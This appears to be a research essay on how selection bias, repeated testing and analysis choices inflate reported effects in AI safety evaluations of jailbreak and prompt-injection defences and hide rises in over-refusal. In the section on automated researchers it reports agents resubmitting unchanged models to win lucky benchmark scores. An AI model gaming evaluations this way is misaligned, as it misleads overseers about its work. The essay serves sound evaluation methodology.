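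Selecting results by any cutoff, not only statistical significance, overstates effects. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) explains this for the experiments that companies run on their websites: the average of the estimates above the cutoff exceeds the true effect, and the inflation can be severe when power is low. This matters for AI safety because, according to Beyer and colleagues, papers on attacks and defences rarely report uncertainty. If authors don't calculate significance, they are presumably selecting by some rougher idea of what looks impressive.

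Cruder filters also inflate the average result considerably. In the running example, if an author drops a system prompt only when it appears to make the model no safer, 79% of the results remain, and their average fall is 7.3 points instead of 5. If a laboratory announces only falls of at least 10 points, it announces 21% of its results, and their average is 13.6 points. Requiring significance gives the average of 15.5 points derived above. When several people apply such cutoffs to the same estimate, it must pass the strictest one to be published. A journal that started to accept weak results would therefore change little if authors continued to hold them back.

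Authors and editors also influence each other, so it is hard to tell which group is responsible for missing negative results. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) argues that in machine learning, authors are reluctant to report negative results and journals are selective, and that the two effects are not trivial to separate. Evidence from other fields suggests that authors do most of the filtering, but they may be responding to what they expect editors to want. Authors with a positive result may also leave out negative results from the same project for fear that these would devalue the work.

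Careful experimental design doesn't prevent this. Gelman (2023), in *A chain as strong as its strongest link?*, discusses education trials that assigned treatments at random, so each estimate was unbiased before selection. Selection still made the published effects too large, often by a factor of two or more. The same bias would arise in a safety evaluation if a team sent identical prompts to both arms, used an accurate judge and made no mistakes, but published only if the fall was significant. Gelman adds that this mainly harms more careful researchers, whose accurate estimates look poor beside the inflated ones.

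### The file drawer

When a study's result affects its chance of publication, the published literature becomes a biased sample of the research. In *Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference*, Scargle shows that under almost any reasonable model, a small number of unpublished studies left in researchers' file cabinets is enough to cause a significant bias. He criticises a once common method for estimating how many unpublished studies would be needed to overturn a published finding, because it treats the unpublished studies as an unbiased sample even though they went unpublished because of their results. In the running example, the non-significant studies average 3.6 points, so a reader who saw only those studies would also get the wrong answer.

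Publication bias is difficult to measure because unpublished studies are missing from the literature. One approach is to check whether the share of published papers with positive results is implausibly high. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a survey by Fanelli of more than 4,600 papers published between 1990 and 2007, in which the share with positive results peaked at 88.6% in 2005. It also cites a comparison in psychology by Scheel and colleagues, in which 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported positive results, against 44% of 71 registered reports, which journals agree to publish before the results are known. Researchers may choose registered reports for their riskier hypotheses, so selection for positive results may not explain the whole 52-point gap, but it could explain much of it.

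The best measurement within machine learning comes from a narrow area, the use of machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow more quickly. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed this work in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*. Of 82 papers that compared their speed with a standard numerical method, 76 claimed to be better and four claimed to be worse. In a wider random sample of articles on machine learning for such equations, 232 abstracts mentioned positive or negative results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both and none mentioned only negative results.

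A high share of wins could mean that the new methods are good, so McGreivy and Hakim also examined a second group of 60 papers, all using a technique that specialists know to be slower than standard methods. Both groups compared their methods' accuracy with that of standard solvers, so without selective reporting they should have reported relative speed about equally often. Instead, 80% of the winning papers gave it in the abstract, compared with 8% of the second group, and 12% of the second group gave it anywhere. The argument depends on the second group's authors having known that their method was slower. McGreivy and Hakim describe their findings as evidence of reporting bias but not proof.

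Their study also shows why a high share of positive results can't be converted directly into an exaggeration ratio. Of the 76 papers that reported beating a standard method, 60 used a weak baseline, such as an unnecessarily slow version of that method. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method performed better in seven. This overstatement comes from the weak baselines and has little to do with random noise.

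A larger training set should not make a classifier less accurate, yet in published studies that use machine learning to diagnose brain disorders, reported accuracy tends to fall as the number of patients grows. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2024) explains this with a model in which teams publish only if their accuracy exceeds a threshold. Small studies have noisier results, so those that pass the threshold are more inflated. Reusing the same test data also inflates accuracy most in small studies, so the decline alone doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

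Saidi and colleagues then estimated what accuracy would be without either bias, and compared their estimates with large studies published later. For schizophrenia, they estimated a limit of 73% (interval 70% to 81%), and a study of 1,100 people reported 80%. The accuracy reported by a very large study of Alzheimer's disease also fell within the predicted interval. For autism, they estimated 87% (interval 80% to 93%), but a study of 1,026 people reported only 75%. If that study is representative, the correction for autism was too small.

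No study appears to have counted how many tests of safety interventions go unpublished. For language models in general, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that luck with the tasks inflated the top scores on 14 benchmarks by between 0.09 and 3.86 points, but those scores were selected by rank rather than by publication. The sample-size method would be hard to apply to safety research because a few standard test sets determine most of the sample sizes. If a defence looked better on a set of 100 prompts than on one of 520, the difference might come from the difficulty of the prompts.

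Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Papers that introduce new attacks would tend to make models and existing defences look weaker than they are, because such a paper is more impressive if its attack succeeds often. Beyer and colleagues also note that most papers report attacks at the settings that maximise the success rate for the available resources. The winner's curse therefore predicts that results will be exaggerated in favour of whatever each paper promotes, so applying a single correction to all reported attack success rates would make some of them less accurate.

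### When the effect is large enough

Researchers who use small test sets can reply that safety interventions often have very large effects. Beyer and colleagues criticize small test sets, but they also cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who used 50 prompts to show that attacks adapted to particular models reach very high success rates. A larger test would have cost more and supported the same conclusion. Cheap experiments also let academic groups with little computing power try more ideas.

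The exaggeration ratio shows when this defence works. The cases below again use separate prompts in each arm, and the normal approximation is rough at the lowest rates.

| True attack success rate | Prompts per arm | Power | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 30% | 50 | 88% | 1.1 |
| 30% to 14% | 100 | 80% | 1.1 |
| 48% to 40% | 100 | 21% | 2.2 |
| 10% to 5% | 100 | 27% | 1.9 |

If an intervention halves a success rate of 60%, most studies with 50 prompts per arm will find a significant effect, so publishing only the significant results hardly exaggerates it. The same is true of halving a rate of 30% with 100 prompts per arm. Smaller effects are exaggerated more. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* reports that spotlighting reduced the success rate from 48% to 40%. If that were the true effect, only about one in five studies with 100 prompts per arm would find it significant, and the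 estimates from those studies would average nearly 18 points instead of 8.

The last row is perhaps the most important for current models. Halving a rate of 10% removes only 5 percentage points. As models become safer, there is less left for an intervention to remove, and test sets that were once large enough become too small. The same problem occurs when researchers compare two good defences with each other instead of with an unprotected model.

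Beyer and colleagues defend small tests with two further arguments. The first is a finding by Polo and colleagues that 100 well-chosen questions can reliably approximate a model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test with more than 15,000 questions. This is a good reason to choose prompts carefully, but careful selection works by reducing the noise per prompt, and MMLU measures capability, not safety. The second is that machine learning has made rapid progress using flawed metrics, which would be surprising if small or biased tests regularly misled researchers about which methods work. This is better evidence that such tests get the direction of effects right than that they get the size right. In the running example, 98% of significant results point in the right direction, although they are three times too large on average. A field that adopted methods based on such results could make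 steady progress while consistently overestimating how much each method contributes.

Readers can't look up a study in the table because they don't know the true effect, but they can get a sense of the exaggeration by comparing the estimate with the smallest one that would have been significant. If a study with a threshold of 12 points reports a fall of 60, selection on significance can have added very little. If it reports a fall of 13 points, the true effect could easily be a third of that, though deciding how far to shrink the estimate takes information from outside the study. A follow-up planned around the 13-point estimate would probably be too small.

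### Side effects that a small test misses

The same lack of power makes small studies likely to miss side effects. Researchers hope to find no increase in over-refusal, and a small test will usually show no significant increase even when there is one. Suppose the intervention in the running example raises the share of harmless requests that the model refuses from 8% to 11%. With 250 harmless prompts per arm, the size of the XSTest set, the standard error of the difference is 2.6 points and the power is 21%, so about four out of five teams would find no significant increase. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, a team would need about 1,500 prompts per arm.

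Both errors make a published intervention look better than it is. In a typical abstract, a team might report that the intervention lowers attack success by 15 points with no significant increase in over-refusal, when it actually lowers attack success by 5 points and raises over-refusal by 3. Teams that find no significant increase still observe a rise of about 2 points on average, but readers who see only "no significant increase" will assume the rise is zero.

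Medicine has the same problem. Tanboga cites a survey by Gates and colleagues in which more than half of the randomised trials with non-significant results claimed "no difference" or "no benefit" in their abstracts. He also cites an older review by Freiman and colleagues, in which only 6% of 71 "negative" trials had at least a 90% chance of detecting a 25% improvement. In one trial of a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of patients with severe lung failure, 35% of treated patients died, compared with 46% of the others. Because the p-value was 0.09, many readers classed the trial as negative, although the data were compatible with a large benefit.

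Tanboga recommends comparing the whole confidence interval with the smallest difference that would matter in practice. If the interval includes both no difference and an important one, the result is inconclusive. Only an interval that excludes every important difference supports the claim that two treatments are about the same. Both results can have a p-value above 0.05, so such a p-value doesn't show which one a study found.

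A non-inferiority test turns this comparison into a decision rule. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses a margin, which is the largest increase in over-refusal that would be acceptable. The test starts from the assumption that the true increase is at least that large, whereas an ordinary test starts from the assumption that the intervention makes no difference. The researcher therefore has to produce evidence that the increase is smaller than the margin. The intervention passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the increase is below the margin. If the true increase equals the margin, the intervention will pass only about 2.5% of the time.

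Suppose the non-inferiority margin is 3 points, and the model refuses 20 of 250 harmless prompts without the intervention and 22 of 250 with it. The observed increase is 0.8 points with a p-value of about 0.75, which many papers would report as no effect on over-refusal. But the confidence interval runs from a fall of 4.1 points to a rise of 5.7, which exceeds the margin, so the intervention fails the test. The same refusal rates on 2,500 prompts per arm would give an interval from −0.7 to 2.3 points, and the intervention would pass.

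Failing the test doesn't show that an intervention is harmful. With 250 prompts per arm, an intervention with no effect on over-refusal would pass less than a quarter of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, a team would need about 1,280 prompts per arm. Using the same prompts in both arms can reduce the number needed. If only 5% of the prompts changed outcome between the arms, in equal numbers each way, about 440 would be enough.

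These numbers are achievable. Beyer and colleagues note that over-refusal takes much less computation to measure than resistance to attacks, because each harmless prompt needs only one response and no search for a successful attack. They mention CoCoNot, a dataset of 1,306 prompts similar to those in XSTest, which no work on defences had used when they wrote in 2025. They also warn that some larger sets contain too few challenging prompts. This shortage matters more in a non-inferiority test than in an ordinary one. If the prompts are so obviously harmless that no model would refuse them, both arms will have refusal rates close to zero and even a badly over-cautious model will pass.

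The margin depends on a judgement about how much inconvenience to users a given gain in safety is worth, which researchers can't derive from statistics. Researchers should also test each new model against the original model, because small increases in over-refusal that pass a test against the previous version can add up unnoticed. If a developer adds five interventions in turn and each raises over-refusal by 2.5 points, each could pass a large test with a 3-point margin against the version before it, but over-refusal would have risen by 12.5 points in total.

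## Choosing the best of many candidate methods

A team that never calculates a p-value can still overstate its results by trying several versions of an intervention and reporting the best. Suppose a team writes ten system prompts, each with a true attack success rate of 20%, and tests each one on a different set of 100 harmful prompts. The standard error of each measured rate is 4 points. As in the earlier example with five wordings, the winner is usually the system prompt with the luckiest draw of harmful prompts, and its measured rate will be about 14% on average.

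### How lucky the best candidate is

To calculate the size of this error, let Z be a candidate's luck, measured in standard errors and normally distributed. The luckiest of N independent candidates has a Z below some value z only if all N do, which has probability Φ(z)^N. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the luckiest candidate's Z, and the mean of that distribution is

g(N) = ∫ z × N × φ(z) × Φ(z)^(N − 1) dz

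If the candidates are equally good, the winner is the luckiest one, and its score overstates its true performance by an average of g(N) standard errors, where N is the number of candidates. For two candidates, g(N) is 1/√π, or about 0.56. For larger N, g(N) is computed numerically.

| Equally good candidates | g(N) | Overstatement, standard error of 4 points | Overstatement, standard error of 2 points |
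|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 13.0 | 6.5 |

Most of the overstatement comes from the first few candidates. Going from one candidate to ten adds about 6 points, and going from ten to 100 adds only about 4 more. Halving the standard error halves the overstatement but takes four times as many prompts per candidate.

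Testing the winner for significance doesn't solve the problem. If ten system prompts have no effect and the team compares each with its own baseline, there is a 22% chance that at least one shows a significant fall in attack success. With 100 such prompts, the chance is 92%.

### Correlated errors and real differences

The table shows the worst case for normally distributed errors of a given size, because it assumes that the candidates' errors are independent and that all candidates are equally good, and both assumptions are usually false.

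Errors are correlated when a team tests all its candidates on the same prompts. As in a paired comparison of two arms, the shared difficulty of the prompts cancels out, so only the part of the error that differs between candidates matters for selection. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of r, the expected overstatement becomes

overstatement = √(1 − r) × standard error × g(N)

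A correlation of 0.75 halves the overstatement, from 6 points to 3 for the best of ten methods and from 10 points to 5 for the best of 100.

Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured the effect of testing all candidates on the same questions. They ran one language model in eight configurations, varying the temperature, whether the prompt included worked examples, and whether the model reasoned step by step. They then repeatedly picked the configuration with the best score on a sample of questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the winning score exceeded the true accuracy of the best configuration by 3.1 points on average. When each configuration answered its own eight questions, 64 in total, the excess was 18.9 points,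 about six times as large. Having an eighth of the questions would by itself multiply the error by only about 2.8. The rest of the increase comes from the configurations' errors no longer being correlated and from noise that hides the real differences between configurations.

They also found that the normal approximation can predict far too much overstatement near the ends of the scale. For three groups of small classifiers, all more than 95% accurate and each tested on eight items, it predicted an overstatement of nearly 8 points, but the actual figure was between 2.1 and 2.4. The same should hold for attack success rates close to zero. If every candidate has a true rate of 3%, none can look more than 3 points better than it is, because a measured rate can't fall below zero.

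Real differences also reduce the bias, because a candidate that is far ahead of the others will win without any luck. de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, prove that differences in true performance can never push the top score further above the best candidate's true value than it would be if all the candidates were equal. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the case where true effects are normally distributed. If s is the standard deviation of the true effects and e is the part of the standard error that candidates don't share, then

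winner's luck = g(N) × e² / √(s² + e²)

winner's real advantage over the average candidate = g(N) × s² / √(s² + e²)

With e at 4 points, the results are as follows.

| Spread of true effects (s) | Luck, best of 10 | Real advantage, best of 10 | Luck, best of 100 | Real advantage, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 6.2 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 2 points | 5.5 | 1.4 | 9.0 | 2.2 |
| 4 points | 4.4 | 4.4 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
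| 8 points | 2.8 | 11.0 | 4.5 | 17.9 |

A search among rewordings of one system prompt probably belongs near the top of this table, where most of the winner's apparent advantage is luck, while a search among very different methods, such as a filter, a system prompt and three kinds of training, probably belongs near the bottom.

When candidates differ in true value, the size of the winner's curse depends on what the winning score is compared with. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes between the true value of the best candidate and the true value of the candidate that won. The second comparison is the one that matters to a developer who deploys the winner. In the MMLU-Pro experiment with shared questions, the chosen configuration was on average 0.4 points less accurate than the best one, so its score overstated the best configuration's accuracy by about 3.1 points and its own by about 3.5.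 A team can therefore make a nearly optimal choice and still report a score that is several points too high.

### A hundred prompts that behave like three

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*, an August 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, measures the bias in searches for a good prompt. Two small language models performed tasks unrelated to safety, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, sentences as subjective or objective, and news articles by topic. The study recorded which items the models got right under each of 105 to 111 candidate prompts. It used these results to simulate searches, drawing some of the prompts and items, picking the prompt that scored best on those items, and comparing that score with the prompt's accuracy on fresh data.

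The study varied the number of prompts from 1 to 100 and the number of items from 20 to 200. The bias grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly with the square root of the number of items, as the theory predicts. With 100 prompts and 100 items, it reached 8.8 percentage points on the task of spotting subjective sentences. On all three tasks, the simulations also reproduced the bias of a real evolutionary search, in which a program repeatedly mutates and recombines the best prompts.

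The preprint then estimates the effective number of candidates, meaning the number of independent candidates that would behave like the real pool. One method uses the correlation between the prompts' results, and another finds the number of independent candidates that would produce the observed gap. Both give about 1.5 to 3.5 for the pool of more than 100 prompts. Prompts written by a language model varied the least, and 100 of them were equivalent to only two to four independent candidates. 100 handwritten prompts, or 100 paraphrases and mutations, would have been equivalent to 14 to 24.

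The preprint's effective counts imply that selection bias is smaller in real pools than among independent candidates, although the preprint claims the opposite. The score of the best of 100 independent, equally good candidates is about 2.5 standard errors too high, but with an effective count of 3.5 the excess is less than one standard error. In the preprint's comparison of reporting methods, a correction that assumed all the candidates were independent also overshot so badly that it was worse than no correction, which would not happen if the real bias were larger than in the independent case.

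The largest bias is also hard to reconcile with the low effective counts. A yes-or-no score on 100 items has a standard error of at most 5 points, so a bias of 8.8 points is at least 1.76 standard errors, and about 16 independent candidates would produce a bias of 1.76. Perhaps the preprint scales its effective count by something other than one candidate's standard error, such as the spread of scores across the whole pool. Until someone resolves this, the measured biases are more useful than the effective counts, and neither supports the claim of inflation.

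The six reporting methods were:

- the winner's raw score, with no correction
- a simple split, with separate items for choosing and for reporting
- a correction based on the full number of candidates
- the same correction based on the effective number
- cross-fitting, where the two halves of the items swap roles and the team averages the results
- a bootstrap estimate of the bias

The study compared the methods on bias, mean squared error (which also penalises noisy estimates) and how often their 90% intervals contained the true accuracy. The correction based on the effective number did better than the one based on the full number on all three measures, and no other method had a lower mean squared error.

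The preprint also covers how to divide a fixed budget between more prompts and more items. On tasks where accuracy was already close to its ceiling, it was best to use almost the whole budget on items. Where accuracy had more room to improve, trying more prompts continued to help. If this carries over to safety, a team working on a model that already refuses nearly every attack should test a few system prompts thoroughly rather than many briefly.

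### Automated researchers and the best of 150

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe the largest search for safety interventions with published details in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They built automated researchers from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and set them to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs). For each behaviour, five of these agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and submitted it for scoring on three to five public benchmarks. It could see the scores of all the agents' methods before proposing another. In total, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

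A method's score is the share it closes of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven.

Chen and colleagues warn that the automated result is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The best human idea was also selected by score, but from only about four ideas per behaviour, each trained with three random seeds. If all the methods were equally good and had independent errors of the same size, the best score of 150 would be about 2.6 standard errors too high and the best of four about 1.0. The real bias is presumably smaller, since the methods shared test items and differed in quality. The human researchers also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, so Chen and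 colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

Some agents deliberately exploited the noise. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 trajectories (records of an agent's work on one method) for cheating, and in 26 of them the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The resubmitted candidates are equally good, so their scores differ only by chance. If repeated scores for the same model have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten will be about 3 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues excluded the flagged trajectories, only one of which had reached the top three for its behaviour. This doesn't remove the bias, because 150 honest attempts also produce lucky scores.

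Whether the methods really work therefore depends on data that played no part in choosing them. The study used its data in several ways.

| Data | Role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five scored benchmarks per behaviour | Ranking all the methods | Top scores biased upwards |
| Held-out benchmark, applied to the top-ranked method | Test | Better than the untrained model on all ten behaviours |
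| Held-out benchmark, applied to several leading methods | Choosing one method for further tests | Not an unbiased test of the chosen method |
| Audits with Petri, a tool in which one model probes another in conversation | Test of the chosen method | Safer than the untrained model in almost every comparison |

The agents never saw the held-out benchmark. If the top-ranked methods had no effect, they would beat the untrained model on all ten behaviours only about once in a thousand tries, so selection can't explain the improvement. The chosen methods also kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This evidence is a little weaker because it relies partly on the held-out benchmark, which was also used to help choose the methods. However, the Petri audits of the larger models are consistent with it.

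The winner's advantage over an ordinary method is less clear. For two behaviours, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions in the ranking, using a harm scale from 1 to 10. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1, in the same order. A mid-ranked method was enough to get most of the benefit. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks or the small models may have reached their limits, or that the gains continue too slowly to detect with four methods per behaviour. Luck would produce the same pattern, because methods near the top of a noisy ranking differ less in quality than their scores suggest.

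An experiment with a single benchmark failed for a different reason. When the agents optimised against only one prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 71% of the headroom on it. On two others it closed 2% and −12%, so it made the model worse on one of them. The benchmarks average about 200 test examples, so luck can't account for a gain that large. The method had really improved the model on that benchmark, but not its resistance to prompt injection in general. Three other teams, each optimising against one jailbreak benchmark, also produced winning methods with almost no average benefit on the benchmarks they hadn't used.

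Selection can also hide side effects. Each method had to pass a check that it didn't significantly reduce the model's general abilities, but the check could miss losses of up to about 11 to 13 points. On IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions, all ten reported methods scored lower than the untrained models. For five of the behaviours, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. No single drop was statistically significant, but it's unlikely that all ten scores would fall by chance.

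Two longer searches on larger models had a similar check for over-refusal, and both winners barely passed it. One cleared the limit by 0.001 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the other had a confidence interval that started exactly at the limit. In both searches, every method that scored higher than the winner had failed a check for side effects, nearly always the one for over-refusal. When refusing more raises the safety score, the highest-scoring method that passes will tend to be close to the limit, and some methods that close will have passed by luck.

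### Choosing among published interventions

Readers also select methods. A developer who adopts the defence with the largest reported effect in the literature is choosing the best of many noisy estimates, even if every study was sound and researchers published them all.

Simpson (2022), in *A Recipe for Disappointment*, describes this problem in education, where policymakers choose teaching programmes by their effect sizes. He simulates a large set of studies whose true effects average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, each measured with a standard error of 0.25. Among the studies that report an effect of 0.6, the average true effect is 0.48, so the reported figure is 25% too high. In about 1.5% of the studies reporting 0.6, the programme does harm. Simpson also examines 106 trials funded by a British charity that publishes all its reports, which largely rules out publication bias, and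 concludes that choosing the larger effects can still lead to substantial overestimates.

Unlike the exaggeration ratio, this calculation infers the true effect from the reported estimate, so it requires some idea of how effects vary across similar interventions.

The correction can change which intervention looks best. Suppose that defences of a certain kind lower attack success by 5 points on average and that their true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points. One paper reports a fall of 15 points with a standard error of 6.3, and another reports a fall of 12 points with a standard error of 2. If true effects and errors are both normally distributed, the best estimate of the true effect is about 9 points for the first defence and 11 for the second, even though the first had the larger reported effect.

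Model rankings have the same weakness. *The Leaderboard Lottery* finds that, in simulations based on a public leaderboard, the top-ranked model was truly the best between 0% and 58% of the time. One correction is a procedure called SIREN, from *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026). The paper also finds that relying on the winner's own score can change the decision about what to deploy.

### Using the same test set again

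A search becomes harder to analyse when each new candidate builds on earlier scores, as it did for the automated researchers. A change that raised the score only by luck stays in place, and later changes can add more lucky gains on the same test items. In theory, this can inflate scores far more than choosing once from a fixed list. Something similar happens across a research field when researchers develop defences in hundreds of papers using the same few sets of harmful prompts.

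Hu and Tang tested this with small language models that rewrote their own instructions for classification and mathematics tasks. In each of 20 rounds, the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of items. Hu and Tang preregistered their hypotheses and measured every final version on 600 held-out items. The final versions scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection items than on the held-out items when selection used 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256. On one task with 16 selection items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points over the search while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

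The overstatement was worst in relative terms when there was little left to improve. When searches with 16 items started from an instruction that was already good, the average apparent gains on two tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but the changes on held-out data were −2.2 and 0. A developer trying to improve a system prompt that already works well is in the same position.

Reusing the same items also did less harm than one might expect. A lucky version's inflated score makes it harder to beat, so later replacements added less overstatement than the first. Drawing new items for every round didn't improve the final result in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it, although that comparison had only three runs. They also studied GEPA, a published program for optimising prompts. On one task with 16 items, the gain was 38.8 points by GEPA's own scores, but the real gain was 19.2. Larger selection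 sets didn't lead to clearly better prompts, so reusing a small set had distorted the reported gain without making the search much less effective.

The best-known evidence that test sets can remain reliable after heavy use comes from image recognition. Recht and colleagues (2019) evaluated image classifiers on new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had used for years to compare models. Accuracy was lower on the new images, but according to Viakhirev and colleagues' summary of the finding, overfitting through repeated use doesn't explain the drop.

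This is good evidence against assuming that any popular benchmark must be badly inflated, but it applies poorly to small safety evaluations. The usual ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, so a model with 75% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 points, and even the best of 1,000 equally good models with independent errors would be overstated by only about 0.6 points. With 200 harmful prompts, the standard error is about 16 times as large. In Hu and Tang's searches, the final overstatement averaged 7.2 points with 64 items and 1.7 points with 256. JBB-Behaviors has 100 prompts, which is between these sizes, and an overstatement between 1.7 and 7.2 points could easily be as large as the effect of a modest safety intervention.

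## Analysis choices made after seeing the results

A team that tests only one intervention can still select a favourable result through the way it analyses its data. It has to decide which prompts to count, which judge to trust and what to compare the intervention with, and each decision usually has several defensible answers. Statisticians call these decisions researcher degrees of freedom. They cause bias when the results influence them, which can happen even if the team runs only one analysis and does not intend to deceive anyone.

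### One analysis out of many possible ones

Suppose a team tests a filter that does nothing, using prompts that are half about hacking and half about weapons. The team reads the responses and notices that the filter seems to work on the hacking prompts. It remembers that most of the filter's training examples were about hacking, decides that the hacking prompts are the fair test, and calculates a single p-value for them. If the weapons prompts had looked better, the team might have reasoned that weapons requests are more clearly harmful and tested those instead. The team's chance of finding a significant fall in attack success is therefore 4.9%, the same as if it had run both tests and reported the better one. The chance would have been 2.5% if the team had chosen the test before seeing the responses.

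Gelman calls this problem forking paths. The analyst runs only one analysis, but would have run a different one if the data had come out differently. Counting the tests doesn't reveal the problem, because there was only one.

Searching for mistakes can have the same effect. Beyer and colleagues found that an easily missed formatting error in the code of an automated attack lowered its success rate against Meta's model Llama 2 from 91% to 63%. If an error like this affected only the defended model, a useless defence would appear to prevent nearly a third of successful attacks, and the team would have little reason to look for a fault. If an error made a good defence look useless, the team would check its code. Errors that favour the intervention are therefore more likely to remain, even though each correction makes a result more accurate.

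### Free choices in a safety evaluation

| Choice | Defensible options | How results can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Any of several public sets of harmful prompts | Dropping a set as unrealistic after the intervention does badly on it |
| Prompt subset | The full set, a sample, or only clear-cut prompts | Removing "ambiguous" prompts after seeing which attacks succeeded |
| System prompt | None, the developer's default, or a custom one | Keeping the one with which the intervention helps most |
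| Decoding | Greedy, or sampled at some temperature | Making the most favourable temperature the main result |
| Judge | A keyword rule, a language model, or people | Replacing a judge only when its labels hurt the intervention |
| Metric | Success per attempt or per request, absolute or relative change | Putting the most impressive figure in the abstract |
| Baseline tuning | Published settings, or a new search | Ending the search while the new method is still ahead |
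| Checkpoint | Any version of the model saved during training | Reporting the version with the lowest attack success rate |
| Stopping time | A fixed number of prompts, or more if needed | Adding prompts until the difference is significant |

These nine choices allow 512 different analyses even if each has only two options. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) lists 29 such choices for a single study of safety benchmarks.

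Readers often can't tell when a team made its choices. Beyer and colleagues note that researchers often test on only part of a larger set of prompts, in many cases with little or no explanation of how they selected it. There can be innocent reasons for this, such as the compute the attacks require, but without an explanation readers can't tell whether the subset was chosen for such a reason or for its results.

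Analysis choices can also change results when nobody has a motive to prefer one. In an earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras describes a joint exercise in late 2024 by government AI testing bodies from the United States, Britain and Singapore. All three gave the same model the same mathematics test with the same prompting style, but each got a different result. They traced the discrepancy to how they extracted answers from the model's output and to limits on the output's length.

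### How false positives accumulate

If each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one in k independent analyses is

1 − 0.95^k

With five analyses, the chance of at least one false finding is about 23%. It is about 12% for a team that would report only an improvement, because some false findings would show the intervention making the model less safe.

Different analyses of the same responses are rarely independent. Two judges agree on most answers, so a lucky draw of prompts that lowers the measured success rate with one judge will usually lower it with the other. The following table gives the chance of at least one false positive when the test statistics are normally distributed and every pair has the same correlation.

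| Correlation between analyses | 5 analyses | 20 analyses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 13% | 22% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

Twenty analyses with a correlation of 0.8 carry about the same risk as five independent ones. Correlation also reduces how much the effect is overstated, as it does for candidates tested on the same prompts. In the running example with separate prompts, reporting the most favourable of five analyses would add about 7.3 points to the average estimate if the analyses were independent, and about 3.3 points if their correlation were 0.8.

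Adding prompts until a result is significant produces a series of correlated tests, because each test includes all the earlier prompts. If a team tests a useless intervention after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 prompts and stops at the first significant result, its chance of a false positive is about 14%.

The simplest remedy for multiple testing is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of analyses. With five analyses and a threshold of 0.05, each would need a p-value below 0.01. This keeps the overall chance of a false positive at or below 5%, even if the analyses are correlated. But the correction requires knowing how many analyses the team might have run, and a team that chose its analysis after seeing the results doesn't know that number.

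The correction's stricter threshold reduces the number of false findings, but it also makes the winner's curse worse for the real effects that pass. In the running example, the smallest significant fall would grow from 12.4 to 16.2 points, and the average significant fall from 15.5 to about 19, although the true fall is still 5.

### Fourteen points of room

The calculations so far assume that all the analyses estimate the same quantity and differ only by chance, but analysis choices can also change the quantity being estimated. Beyer and colleagues measured the size of this effect by running one attack on the same 100 prompts against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six configurations. They describe all six as genuine attempts at a correct implementation.

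The five configurations with a system prompt differed in details such as conversation formatting and the numerical precision of the model's weights. Their attack success rates ranged from 71% to 85%. Removing the system prompt from the reference configuration lowered the rate from 77% to 47%.

Chance may account for some of the 14-point range. Each rate has a standard error of about 4 points, and five equally vulnerable configurations tested on separate prompts would differ by about 10 points from lowest to highest on average. Using the same prompts for every configuration should reduce this difference, but the experiment can't show how much of the range is due to implementation details. The 30-point drop without a system prompt is far too large to be noise. Its direction is also surprising, because one might expect a system prompt to make a model safer. A team therefore can't assume it knows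 which choice is more cautious.

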